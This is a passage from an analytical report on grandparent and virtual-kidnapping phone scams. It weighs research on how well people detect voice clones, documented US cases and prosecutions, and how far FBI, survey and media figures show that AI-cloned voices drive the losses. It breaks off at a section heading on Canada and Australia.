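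The best support for the argument is that callers took money from families for years using actors and generic recordings. However, the FBI's Erik Arbuthnot estimated that a hundred of those calls failed for each one that worked. Many must have reached people who had no daughter or were with her at the time, and a clone would not have fooled them either. Others may have failed because the voice was wrong. To find out how many, researchers would have to make otherwise identical calls with the right voice and a wrong one, and it would be hard to justify frightening parents for this purpose.

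### Telling a clone from the person it imitates

An accurate clone has a much clearer advantage in calm speech. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone 220 American speakers, each from two recorded responses. They then played pairs of clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without telling them that some voices might be synthetic.

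The typical listener answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, for 83.3% of pairs that matched a person with their clone, and for only 11.1% of pairs from different people with similar voices. These listeners would therefore usually accept a clone of the daughter's voice but reject a stranger who merely sounds like her. However, only 26.6% of listeners accepted every clone they heard, whereas 58.6% accepted every genuine pair.

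In a second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and had to say whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. About a fifth did no better than chance on the clones. Background noise was among the cues listeners mentioned most often, but it did not help them. The most accurate listeners paid more attention to the pace of speech.

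Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for clips that combined both. Unscripted clips also tended to be longer, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of length and spontaneity. They suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. In a family emergency call, the handover to a supposed lawyer or kidnapper removes much of the chance to do this.

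The 60.8% is close to the 62.08% estimate for audio in a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, which combined 56 papers on how well people detect deepfakes of all kinds. The audio estimate is based on only eight separate results, so it is far less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Accuracy also varies a lot with the material. Of the 12 studies that Gohsen and colleagues review, five found accuracy between 60% and 80%, and six found lower accuracy, down to 16% for clips that mixed real and fake speech. The choice of voice synthesis system alone could change accuracy by up to 20%. Several of the studies used fakes made with systems from 2021 or earlier, so people may do worse against current software than an average of past experiments suggests.

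Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, tested whether people found synthetic voices more human than real ones, as experiments had found for synthetic faces. They compared 40 real voices with 40 clones in one experiment and with 40 generic synthetic voices in another, with 50 listeners in each. The clones could sound as real as the human voices but not more so. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, which took away cues that a listener on the phone might use.

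The listeners also rated how trustworthy and dominant each voice sounded, before they learned that any were synthetic. They rated both kinds of synthetic voice as more dominant than the human voices, and some of them as more trustworthy. Sounding dominant would help a caller posing as a lawyer more than one posing as a crying grandchild. The trust ratings are less relevant to this fraud because the listeners were judging strangers reading sentences about rainbows, whereas a grandmother already trusts her grandson, however he sounds.

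### Synthetic voices in a scam script

Bhatti and colleagues came closer to a real fraud by using scam scripts. They wrote openings for four calls, about a bank account, a tax problem, a lottery and a game-show prize. Synthetic voices and human speakers each delivered every opening in both a calm and an urgent tone, producing 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds. Twenty-two Americans labelled each clip as human or AI-generated, or said they were unsure, and got 37.5% right.

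The researchers describe this as worse than chance, which they put at 50%. But they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer, so a listener who chose at random among the three options would score 33%. The $d'$ value is more informative. It was close to zero, meaning that listeners were about as likely to answer "AI" for a human clip as for a synthetic one. "Human" was the most common answer for all four urgent synthetic clips but only two of the four calm ones. With so few listeners and clips, this difference could easily be due to chance, but it would make sense if people take strong emotion as a sign of a real person.

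Listeners' explanations suggest that they take expressiveness as a sign of a human voice. They described flat voices as artificial and treated an "um" or a pause as evidence of a person thinking, even though the researchers had written the same hesitations into the script for both the people and the software. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, since listeners were often "very confident" about wrong answers.

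The experiment used generic synthetic voices of American men, and none of the scripts involved a relative in trouble, so it provides little evidence about voice clones. It does suggest that a target is unlikely to notice when a caller posing as an unknown official uses a generic synthetic voice.

### Familiarity, fear and the phone line

Knowing a voice well could help a target notice small errors in a clone, but it could also make the target more willing to overlook them. The evidence from familiar voices is thin. Gohsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a university professor whose voice the listeners knew, and only 37% of the responses to the clone were correct. The listeners chose among five answers, which ranged from "real" to "fake" and included "no idea", so this figure should not be compared with a coin toss either. The result does suggest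 that people can fail to recognise a clone of a voice they know. But parents who have heard their child every day for fifteen years know that voice much better than listeners know a professor's voice from lectures. Parents also know which words their child uses and how the child addresses them.

Fear might make detection worse by taking up attention. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of a mild distraction on 30 people aged 20 to 36. They first heard about 15 seconds of each of four newsreaders, then judged 24 clips while doing nothing else and another 24 while watching digits on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 68% without the digits and 66% with them, which is not a significant difference. Accuracy was 75% when they watched news footage at the same time, but this part always came last, so practice may have helped.

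These findings don't rule out harm from panic. The digits were only a slight distraction, as just 11 of the 30 listeners found the task easier without them, whereas a parent who believes a kidnapper is holding their child has to remember instructions, drive to a bank and imagine what will happen if they refuse. Accuracy on the clones also varied more between listeners with the digits than without, so some people may cope with distraction much better than others.

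Most of these experiments also gave listeners better sound than a phone does. Barrington's team used recordings that preserved frequencies far above the limit of a traditional call, and Gohsen's played high-quality files through a laptop's loudspeakers. Yang and colleagues review evidence that phone transmission and differences between microphones make speakers' voices measurably less distinct. A phone line hides some of a clone's flaws, and it should also make it harder to notice that the voice belongs to the wrong person, although these experiments do not show how much harder.

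Finally, the target of a scam call gets no warning that the voice may be fake, whereas people asked to sort real voices from fakes in a study know that some are fake. Barrington and colleagues acknowledge that people may pay less attention to the voice in real life and be easier to fool. Their first experiment avoids part of this problem because its listeners did not know about the clones. But those listeners were still concentrating on who was speaking, while a frightened grandmother is more likely to be concentrating on what has happened.

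### Older listeners and training

The evidence is mixed on whether older people are worse at recognising fake voices. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of listeners' age in either experiment, while an earlier study by Müller and colleagues found that detection declined with age. Barrington's listeners ranged from 18 to 77 but averaged 35, so relatively few can have been old. Lavan's team recruited nobody over 65, and only five of Bhatti's 22 listeners were 60 or older. The victims in the Boston case were 84 on average, older than anyone in Barrington's study.

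Hearing loss probably matters at that age, but the disadvantage could be smaller on the phone than in a laboratory. Hearing loss often begins with high frequencies, and a traditional phone call removes many of those for everyone. The amount of money older people lose may also have little to do with how well they detect clones. Callers choose them because they have grandchildren and savings, so an 84-year-old who is no worse than a student at spotting a clone may still receive many more of these calls.

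Results on training are not very encouraging. One study in the review by Gohsen and colleagues found that training sessions could improve detection. However, *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech without making their answers more accurate. General security courses may not help much. About 41% of the listeners in the scam-script experiment had taken one, and they misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

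## Documented cases and the evidence that AI was used

News reports of family emergency scams usually state as fact that the callers used AI. In the best-known cases, the only public evidence for this is that the target recognised the voice. As far as is known, nobody in these cases has recovered the distress audio or found cloning software on a caller's computer, and no court has ruled on how the voice was made.

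A target's recognition of the voice does little by itself to prove that AI was used, because targets were also sure they recognized the voice when callers used actors or stock recordings. A police statement that AI was involved is better evidence, provided the police explain how they know, and a court finding would be stronger still. The best evidence would be a recording of the call, or the caller's software and voice samples, because other people could examine it.

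In a political case of voice cloning in January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire residents received an automated call in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the coming primary. Recordings were easy to find because everyone got the same message, and a New Orleans magician told NBC News that a Democratic operative had paid him to make the audio. Senator Hassan wrote in letters published by the Joint Economic Committee that the person behind the calls later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine.

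### Jennifer DeStefano, Arizona, January 2023

*‘Mom, these bad men have me’*, a 2023 CNN report by Karimi, describes a call Jennifer DeStefano received on January 20, 2023, as she arrived at a dance studio in Scottsdale. The number was unknown, but her 15-year-old daughter Brianna was away training for a ski race, so she answered in case it was a medical emergency. She heard sobbing, and a girl screamed, "Mom! I messed up!" A man told someone to lie down and put her head back, which DeStefano took to mean that rescuers were carrying Brianna off the mountain. He then said he had her daughter, threatened to drug and rape her if DeStefano called the police, and demanded $1 million.

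When DeStefano said she didn't have the money, the caller lowered his demand to $50,000. He proposed to pick her up in a white van and drive her, with a bag over her head, to hand over the cash. She kept muting the call to talk to the other mothers, one of whom had called 911. After about four minutes, somebody handed her another phone with Brianna on the line, safe in bed, and DeStefano paid nothing.

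DeStefano testified to a Senate subcommittee on June 13, 2023. The Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023), lists her as "Victim of AI Deepfake Kidnapping / Extortion Scam". But when CNN reported the case, the police had not verified that the caller used AI. The idea that the call was an AI scam seems to have come up while it was still happening, since DeStefano told KGUN 9, a Tucson television station, that 911 staff had started to tell the group about such a scam. According to The Independent's *Mother testifies about fearing her daughter was kidnapped after AI voice scam*, the police later told her that it was a "prank call" and that they could do nothing because nobody had committed a crime. They therefore had little reason to find out where the voice came from.

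The words DeStefano remembers could have come from almost any daughter. They include a plea for help and the line about "bad men", but no name or detail about the family. She supplied the skiing accident herself. The quick drop from $1 million to $50,000 also suggests that the caller knew little about the family's finances. However, DeStefano's younger daughter Aubrey, who was 13, also heard the screams and believed they were her sister's. Recognition by two people is slightly stronger evidence than recognition by one, although Aubrey was listening beside her mother, who was already screaming for help.

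Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN that as far as he knew, software could not yet clone a voice with the emotional range of a terrified child, though he did not rule it out. His doubt applies to 2023 and is weaker for later cases, although current systems still have trouble with crying. DeStefano said that Brianna was not a screamer and tended to hold her feelings in, so DeStefano may have had few memories of her daughter sobbing to compare with the call.

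### Sharon Brightwell, Florida, July 2025

Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher from Dover, near Tampa, answered her phone on July 9, 2025, and heard a young woman crying. The woman said she had hit a pregnant woman while texting and driving. A man claiming to be her lawyer then told Brightwell that her daughter, April Munroe, was in custody and asked for bail money. He warned Brightwell not to tell the bank what the money was for. She lost $15,000.

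Brightwell told a local television station that nobody could convince her it wasn't her daughter April, because "I know my daughter's cry". WFLA's headline, *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), states the cloning as fact. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, lists the same report more cautiously, under the heading "Purportedly AI-Cloned Voice".

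Accounts differ on whether the call appeared to come from April's number, which bears on whether AI was used. WFLA and The Independent reported that it did. In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the crying woman says the authorities have taken her phone and she is calling from a different one, and AARP, which interviewed Brightwell in 2026, describes the number as unfamiliar. A caller who faked April's number must have known who she was and could also have looked for recordings of her, whereas a caller using a random number may have known nothing about her. Accounts also differ on the sum demanded, with The Nightly's *Sharon Brightwell* putting the bail at $23,000.

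Brightwell's caller used an old story. In February 2020, Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer in Philadelphia, heard what he took to be his son Brett, crying and hurt after a crash that had injured a pregnant woman. A supposed lawyer named Barry Goldstein followed, according to AARP's *Grandparent Scams Take Advantage of Your Love for Your Family*. Prosecutors allege that the Boston callers, who were live performers, also told a story about a crash involving a pregnant woman. Because live performers were already using this script, a live performer is a plausible explanation for Brightwell's call as well.

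### Deborah Del Mastro, California, May 2026

A man called Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, from a local number and said that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, Sarah. Del Mastro then heard a woman who sounded as if she was having a panic attack say that she loved her mother and was sorry and scared. The voice cut off after a few words.

The man ordered her not to speak to anyone and sent her and her husband from place to place for more than five hours. She wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. He finally told her to pick up Sarah at a grocery store. When Sarah wasn't there, Del Mastro called her and learned that she had been at work all day. Arshad reported that, as of October 2026, the Martinez police were still investigating and Del Mastro did not expect to get the money back.

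Arshad's headline says the scammers cloned Sarah's voice, but the article's only evidence is that Del Mastro recognized it. Her description of how the call began gives some reason for doubt. In Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026), she recalls that the man began by asking, "Who is this?" When she asked him the same question, he replied that he was someone she needed to talk to. He then asked whether her daughter was prone to panic attacks.

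A caller who had cloned Sarah Del Mastro's voice would normally know whom he was calling. He might still have asked his questions to check that the right person had answered, but they fit a caller with a stock recording of a panicking woman at least as well. A mother who has just been asked about her daughter's panic attacks is ready to hear the next panicking voice as her daughter's. The ransom is also small for a fraud that required research into one family, and the wire transfers to Mexico match the older virtual kidnappings that the FBI investigated from Los Angeles.

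### The New Hampshire prosecution

Oumar Diallo, a 22-year-old from the Bronx, is one of the few people to go to prison for a family emergency scam in which victims reported a cloned voice. The Laconia Daily Sun, citing court papers, reports that the charges arose from calls to three households in April 2024.

On April 15, a father in Bedford took a call from a New Hampshire number and believed he was talking to his son. The caller said he had been in a crash that killed a woman and her unborn child. Someone posing as a lawyer named Richard Egan asked for $20,000 bail and stayed on the phone while the father drove to the bank. A man in a navy suit, with his face covered, collected the envelope of money at the house. When a caller later demanded another $15,000, the father went to the police. The same day, a woman in New Boston gave a courier $24,000, and the next day a 76-year-old woman in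 Meredith paid the same amount for a granddaughter supposedly in jail in another state.

The New Boston woman photographed the courier's Jeep, and the police traced it through rental records. They arrested Diallo in California later that month. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to six charges, including theft by deception and receiving stolen property.

Sources disagree about when Diallo went to prison. Hassan's letters of April 2026 date the sentence to June 2025, but the local news site MyKeeneNow reported at the time of the plea that the court had set sentencing for July 18. The New Hampshire Union Leader article that Hassan cites, "Bronx Man Gets 4 to 8 Years for Role in 'Grandparent Scam'", is dated September 24, 2025. The sentence therefore probably came in September, and June may be the month of the plea. Hassan also wrote that Diallo stole "around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families",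 which must mean about $20,000 from each, since the three payments total $68,000.

The evidence that AI was used comes from the victims. The New Boston woman was convinced that she had heard her grandson, and she suspected voice cloning. Another victim described "my son's voice full of terror", a phrase that the Union Leader printed and Hassan repeated as a description of a "deepfake call". The charges reported by The Laconia Daily Sun concern false stories, false names and stolen money. Diallo could be guilty of all of them whether or not the voice was cloned, so his conviction does not show whether AI was used.

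Diallo also probably never spoke as anybody's son. The Bedford police officer's affidavit names him as the alleged caller, but prosecutors later described him as a courier, and he followed his plea hearing through an interpreter. The police believe that he did not act alone, and whoever made the calls would know how the voices were produced. Two of the calls went to different families on the same day, each with a different relative to imitate. Making a clone for each family would have taken far more preparation than having a few people cry on the phone.

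### Other reports

In August 2024, police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, said they were investigating dozens of calls in which criminals had allegedly used AI to sound like relatives or law enforcement officers. At least two residents believed the callers, and one paid $5,000. Hassan's summary does not explain what evidence the police had that the voices were synthetic. If they relied on what residents told them, their statement adds little to those accounts.

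Schildhorn told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had been "the intended victim of a scam that utilized my son's voice" (Schildhorn (2023), in *Modern Scams*). He did not pay. The attempt took place in February 2020, when voice cloning from a short sample was still mainly done by researchers and hobbyists, which makes a clone less likely, though not impossible.

Jay Shooster's parents nearly paid $30,000 for his supposed bail in Florida in 2024. Shooster suspected that the scammers had cloned his voice from the 15 seconds he had recently spoken on television. The appearance shows that a stranger could have found a recording of his voice, but not that anyone used it. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Voice-Cloning Scam Targets Florida Family* (2024) contradicts itself about the outcome, stating first that the parents almost paid and then that the father wired the money. Databases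 like the OECD's mostly collect news stories, so an entry in one is not a second source.

Cases from other countries rest on similar evidence. The Washington Post reported in March 2023 that the parents of Benjamin Perkin, a Canadian, had sent 21,000 Canadian dollars (about $15,400) through a bitcoin terminal. A supposed lawyer had told them that their son had killed an American diplomat in a car crash, then put on a voice they were sure was his. Perkin had posted videos about snowmobiling on YouTube, but the family did not know where the callers had got his voice. The German police office assistant was also sure she had heard her daughter. The South Korean regulator's alert attributes the crying to AI, but it is an official statement about a pattern of calls, not a forensic examination of one of them.

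| Case | Imitated person | Demand | Paid | Public evidence of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeStefano, Arizona, 2023 | Daughter, 15 | $1 million, then $50,000 | Nothing | Recognition by mother and sister |
| Perkin, Canada, reported 2023 | Son, 39 | C$21,000 | C$21,000 | Recognition by parents |
| Diallo prosecution, New Hampshire, 2024 | Sons or grandsons, a granddaughter | $20,000 to $24,000 per family, and $15,000 more from one | $68,000 in total | Recognition and suspicion by victims |
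| Merrimack County, New Hampshire, 2024 | Relatives and officers | Various | $5,000 by one resident | Police statement |
| Brightwell, Florida, 2025 | Adult daughter | $15,000 or $23,000 | $15,000 | Recognition by mother |
| Del Mastro, California, 2026 | Daughter, 37 | Thousands of dollars | $5,400 | Recognition by mother |
| South Korea, 2026 | Schoolchildren | About 500,000 won | Not known | Regulator's statement |

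### Why the audio rarely survives

Most phones do not record calls unless the user has set them to. Phone companies log numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The distress audio usually lasts a few seconds at the start of the call, before the target has any reason to think of evidence. By the time a parent suspects a fraud, the supposed lawyer or kidnapper has been talking for minutes or hours. Florida and California, where Brightwell and Del Mastro live, also generally require everyone on a call to consent to recording, although California makes an exception for evidence of crimes such as extortion.

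DeStefano's case came closer than most to leaving a recording of the scam call, because the 911 service records its calls. But another mother called 911 after the girl's voice had given way to the man's, and in the audio that the police gave CNN, DeStefano is shouting in the background. In Bedford, a security camera filmed the courier who took the money at the door, but the police had no recording of the person who had imitated the son.

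A live performance, a stock recording and a cloned voice would all normally leave the same traces, a spoofed number and a frightened relative's memory of the call, so the missing recordings are not evidence that the callers used actors. Investigators need evidence from the callers' side to tell the three apart, and they get it only in the larger cases.

### What investigators find in call centres

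In March 2025, federal prosecutors in Vermont announced charges against 25 Canadians over a grandparent scam that had allegedly taken more than $21 million from older people in over 40 states. The group worked from call centres in and around Montreal between 2021 and June 2024. When Canadian police searched the premises, they allegedly found many of the defendants on calls to older people in Virginia. The prosecutors' announcement describes lists of possible victims with their ages and estimated incomes, and people who posed as grandchildren, lawyers and bail bondsmen. It does not mention AI or voice cloning.

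In a similar case in the same federal court in Burlington, Judge William K. Sessions III sentenced Dave Leblanc, a 28-year-old from Florida, to 37 months in October 2025 for his part in an international grandparent scam. Sessions called it one of the most serious fraud schemes he had seen since joining the bench in 1995. Prosecutors described the scheme's sophistication in terms of its organisation, with dozens of people playing specific roles, according to the Valley News (2025).

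The Kentucky case, which covered fraud in 2020 and 2021, was also labour-intensive. One courier travelled from Panama to collect money, and another man sometimes guarded the cash in a safe house. The victims lost more than $3 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced that a manager extradited from Colombia to the United States had to repay $963,290. More recently, Noovo Info's *Un Canadien est condamné aux États-Unis pour avoir fraudé des personnes âgées* (2026) reported that a man from New Brunswick received a 33-month sentence in the United States for taking part in a grandparent scam.

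Prosecutors do not have to mention cloning even if they find it. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money by deception, and a false story in anyone's voice meets that requirement. But they have some reason to mention cloning, because it would make the fraud look more calculated and would interest the press. In the Vermont case, the police entered working call centres, where any cloning software should have been on the computers. The lack of any reference to cloning is therefore fairly good evidence that this group relied mainly on people. The allegations in the Boston case suggest the same.

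These cases are weaker evidence of what groups do now. The Vermont calls ended in June 2024, and investigations of this size take years, so a group that switched to synthetic voices in 2025 or 2026 might not appear in court papers yet. Large groups may also be the slowest to switch, since they already have staff who can do the voices. A small group without fluent English speakers has more to gain from the software.

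### Infant cries

There appears to be no confirmed case of family emergency fraud that used a synthetic infant's cry. The usual stories, in which a relative has crashed a car, needs bail or begs a grandparent to keep a secret, do not work with a baby. A caller could claim to have kidnapped one, but parents usually know where their baby is and can often check immediately, so a grandparent in another city would be easier to deceive.

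People sometimes confuse this possibility with an older rumour about criminals who play a recording of a crying baby outside a house to lure a woman into opening the door. It spread by email in about 2003, when a serial killer was murdering women around Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and has returned many times on social media. Fact-checkers found no real case behind it. The rumour concerns physical attacks and an ordinary recording, so it is not an early example of this fraud, even if somebody has since tried the trick.

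### Altered proof-of-life pictures

In December 2025, the FBI warned that virtual kidnappers were sending families altered pictures as proof that a hostage was alive. The criminals usually text the family and threaten violence unless they are paid at once. They then send a photo or video made by altering pictures from social media or other public sites. Schneier (2025) cited the warning in *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams* and commented that AI can now fake images, video and audio.

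The FBI advised families to compare the picture with genuine photos of the person. The fakes often leave out a tattoo or scar or get body proportions wrong. Some senders use disappearing messages so that the family cannot look closely.

The 2025 warning about altered pictures is better grounded than most claims about cloned voices, because a picture can stay on the target's phone, where police can compare it with the original photo. But it is not evidence about voices. An FBI spokesperson told CNN in 2023 that the agency had seen no rise in virtual kidnappings since AI tools became common. A scammer who texts a convincing picture may not need distress audio at all. If the scammer also calls, the picture has already led the parent to expect that person's voice.

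## How common the fraud is and how much it costs

Americans reported losing more than $5 million to family emergency scams to the FBI in 2025, out of nearly $21 billion for all internet crime. Most victims never tell a federal agency, so the real loss is probably several times higher. The losses of hundreds of millions of dollars or more in news reports about voice cloning come mostly from other kinds of fraud. No official count shows how many of the calls used a synthetic voice.

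### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* covers about a million complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. It is the first edition to count AI-related complaints, which numbered 22,364 and involved losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses, or about 71%, and distress scams for "over $5 million", or about 0.56%.

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it contains a reference to AI. A grandmother's complaint therefore counts if she says she suspects the voice was cloned, even if she is wrong, but not if the clone was so convincing that she never suspected it. A complaint about losing money on a fake AI trading program would presumably count too, even if the fraudsters used no AI.

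It is unclear whether all of the $5 million belongs under this label. The figure appears in the chapter on AI, just after a description of voice cloning, but the FBI says only that victims claimed these losses "to distress scams" and doesn't give the number of complaints. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 357 complaints of "emergency scams", with losses of $2.7 million, or about $7,600 each. At that average, losses of $5 million would mean about 660 complaints. But the FBI lists only 626 AI-related complaints for all confidence and romance fraud, which includes both grandparent scams and romance scams. Either the average loss rose a lot in 2025 or the $5 million includes complaints that never mentioned AI. The comparison is rough because the FBI's breakdown by crime type omits about 40% of the AI-related complaints without explanation.

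The $5 million probably leaves out some virtual kidnappings, because the FBI assigns each complaint to a single type of crime and a ransom demand fits its definition of extortion. AI-related extortion accounted for 1,764 complaints and $2.9 million in losses. Many of these complaints may concern sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, since the centre received more than 75,000 submissions about that in 2025. Even if every AI-related extortion complaint were a virtual kidnapping, the combined loss would be about $8 million, under 1% of the AI-related total. Virtual kidnappings whose victims did not mention AI would be included in the $122 million in reported losses from all types of extortion.

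People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of the AI-related losses in 3,143 complaints, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Callers usually ask for far less than that as bail, so most of this money was probably lost to investment fraud as well.

### Whether losses have grown

The FBI has published figures for this fraud before, under several names.

| Period | FBI's category | Complaints | Reported losses |
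|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 to June 2021 | Grandparent and person-in-need scams | Not given | $13 million |
| January to September 2023 | Grandparent scams | More than 195 | At least $1.9 million |
| 2024 | Emergency scams | 357 | $2.7 million |
| 2025 | Distress scams | Not given | Over $5 million |

The first figure comes second-hand from TheBlaze's *AI-driven scams target older Americans, responsible for $1 billion in losses*, and the second from an FBI warning about grandparent scams. Losses nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, as one would expect if voice cloning had made the fraud more effective. But losses were already almost $9 million a year ($13 million in 18 months) before cheap cloning services were widely available. The categories may also differ in what they cover, so the table does not establish whether losses are rising or falling.

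The case of the Montreal group charged in Vermont suggests that the FBI hears about only a small part of the fraud. The group allegedly took more than $21 million between 2021 and June 2024, or at least $6 million a year, which is more than twice what the FBI recorded for the entire country in 2024. A victim who gave cash to a courier after a phone call may well go to the local police and has little reason to think of contacting an internet crime centre.

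### How much goes unreported

Surveys can reach victims who never reported the fraud. For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, with funders including banks, phone companies and Meta. About 6% of adults said scammers had tricked them out of money in 2025. Gallup multiplied this share by the adult population and the average loss to estimate total losses of about $68 billion, with a 95% confidence interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. The interval is wide because a few very large losses strongly affect the average, while the typical victim lost about $500.

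These figures are for scams of every kind. Gallup asked the 472 people whose households had lost money about their costliest scam, and 12%, equivalent to about 57 people, said it had included AI or a deepfake. They had to judge this for themselves. Multiplying $68 billion by 12% gives about $8 billion for AI scams, but this estimate is valid only if scams with and without AI cost the same on average. It also covers much besides phone calls, such as fake celebrity advertisements. Scammers most often posed as tech support workers, bank employees, officials and financial advisers.

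Gallup found similar rates of victimisation across age groups, but in the FBI's data people over 60 lost $7.7 billion in 2025, far more than any other age group. Both can be true if older victims lose larger sums or are more likely to file a complaint. Older people are also targeted more often. About seven in ten people aged 60 and over receive a suspected scam every day, compared with about four in ten people under 30, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in Claims Journal's *Americans Are Inundated With Scams. Why Do So Few Victims Report Them?* (2026). Gallup's finding may not apply to grandparent scams, since callers posing as grandchildren have to reach grandparents.

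Victims reported only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They were much more likely to tell their bank (55%). Among those who told nobody, 75% thought a report would not get their money back, and 58% were unsure where to make one. Victims reported 20% of scams that cost $2,000 or more to the federal government, compared with 3% of those that cost under $125.

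These rates allow a rough estimate of the true cost of family emergency scams. If $R$ is the reported loss and $r$ is the share of all losses that victims report, the total loss $L$ is

$$L = \frac{R}{r}$$

With $R$ at $5 million, the 20% rate gives $25 million. Gallup also found that victims reported 7% of all scams to federal law enforcement, including the FBI. That rate gives about $71 million.

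Both results depend on the $5 million covering family emergency scams generally and on victims of these scams complaining as often as other victims do. They may complain less often, because some will be too ashamed to report that a stranger passed for their grandson, or more often, because some will already have called the police, believing the kidnapping was real. The calculation also uses the share of scams that victims report as if it were the share of lost money they report.

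The 20% rate is probably too high for this purpose, because it includes people who told only the FTC, so $25 million is probably too low. The 7% rate is probably too low, because it includes many small losses that victims did not bother to report. It is also imprecise, because with 472 respondents the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 10%, which would put the higher estimate between $50 million and $125 million.

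At the 2024 average of $7,600 per complaint, losses of $25 million to $71 million would mean 3,300 to 9,400 cases a year. Gallup estimates that about 15 million adults lost money to scams in 2025, so family emergency fraud accounts for a very small share of victims, though many more people must receive such a call and pay nothing.

Other ways of scaling up reported losses give similar or wider results. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies the FBI's losses by 7.1, which would raise $5 million to about $36 million. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* reports that the FTC estimates people over 60 lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion to fraud that year, or about 4 to 34 times the $2.4 billion they reported. The same multiples would put losses to family emergency scams between $21 million and $170 million.

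### Why company surveys find so much more

Company surveys suggest that calls using cloned voices are common. In a survey of 1,614 American adults for Truecaller, which makes a caller ID and call-blocking app, 29.7% said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year (Lindberg 2026, *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks*). In a 2024 survey published by Starling Bank, a British online bank, 28% of UK adults said an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the previous year.

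Truecaller's figure includes calls that imitated celebrities and public figures, such as a robocall in a politician's voice, as well as relatives. The published results do not separate the three groups. Respondents also had to judge whether a voice was AI-generated, which people do badly. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, listeners who knew that some voices were fake still mistook about a third of the real ones for AI.

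Mistaken reports of cloned-voice calls distort a survey most when such calls are rare. Suppose one adult in 1,000 has received one, and 5% of the others wrongly believe they have. A survey would then find a rate of about 5%, about fifty times the true rate, even if everybody answered honestly.

Truecaller's respondents also seem unusual. Of them, 24.8% said they had lost money to a phone or text scam in the past year, whereas Gallup found 6% for scams through any channel. Gallup recruits its panel by random sampling, mainly of phone numbers, and takes answers by post from people without email. Truecaller's survey was online, and Lindberg does not explain how the company that ran it found its respondents. If they volunteered because the subject interested them, victims would be overrepresented. Truecaller also has a commercial interest in a high number, although that does not make the answers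 false.

Lindberg concludes that deepfakes "more than double the likelihood that a scam succeeds". Of the people who had lost money to scammers, 53% had received a deepfake call, compared with 22% of targets who had not lost money. These figures imply that about 55% of the people who reported a deepfake call had lost money, more than double the rate of about 23% among other targets. But they may have lost the money to a different scammer. People who get more scam calls are more likely both to hear a synthetic voice and to lose money to some other scam. People who have lost money may also be more willing to believe that the voice was a deepfake, because that makes the loss easier to explain.

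### How the figures grow

Coverage often presents the FBI's $893 million as though voice cloning caused most of it. Malwarebytes' *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026) names voice cloning first among the "main drivers" of AI scams. 9to5Mac's *FBI says cyber fraud cost Americans $21B last year* attributes the whole sum to voice cloning, forged documents and deepfake videos, and gives it in pounds instead of dollars. OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scams Cause Major Financial Losses in the US* (2026), a machine-written summary, goes further. It describes criminals who clone the voices of loved ones and says the FBI and FTC reported "hundreds of millions" lost to such scams, about a hundred times the FBI's figure for distress scams.

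The Consumer Federation of America multiplied the $893 million by 7.1 to get $6.3 billion, and wrote in *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the national total. However, the FBI uses "AI related" as an extra label on complaints that it has already counted as investment fraud, extortion and so on. The $148 billion therefore already includes the $6.3 billion.

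Other inflated figures come from broad categories that have little to do with AI. TheBlaze reported that AI-driven schemes cost older Americans $1.1 billion in 2022. That sum appears to be older people's losses to all fraud reported to the FTC, which rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024. Newsday defined impostor scams as those in which a criminal uses AI to pose as a trusted person, then gave the FTC's total of nearly $2 billion for nine months, which includes impostor scams that don't use AI. Losses in this category reached $3.5 billion in 2025, according to Quartz (2026), and more than half went to people posing as businesses or government agencies.

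WFTV's *AI voice cloning scams cost victims millions* attributes the $5 million figure to new research by Trend Micro and says that all of the money went to callers who used AI to imitate relatives. The FBI is probably the original source, since its figure matches in sum, year and type of scam, but its wording does not support the claim that every caller used AI. AARP's *New FBI Report* is more careful, listing "family in distress" calls and investment deepfakes together as examples of what the $893 million includes.

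### Canada and Australia

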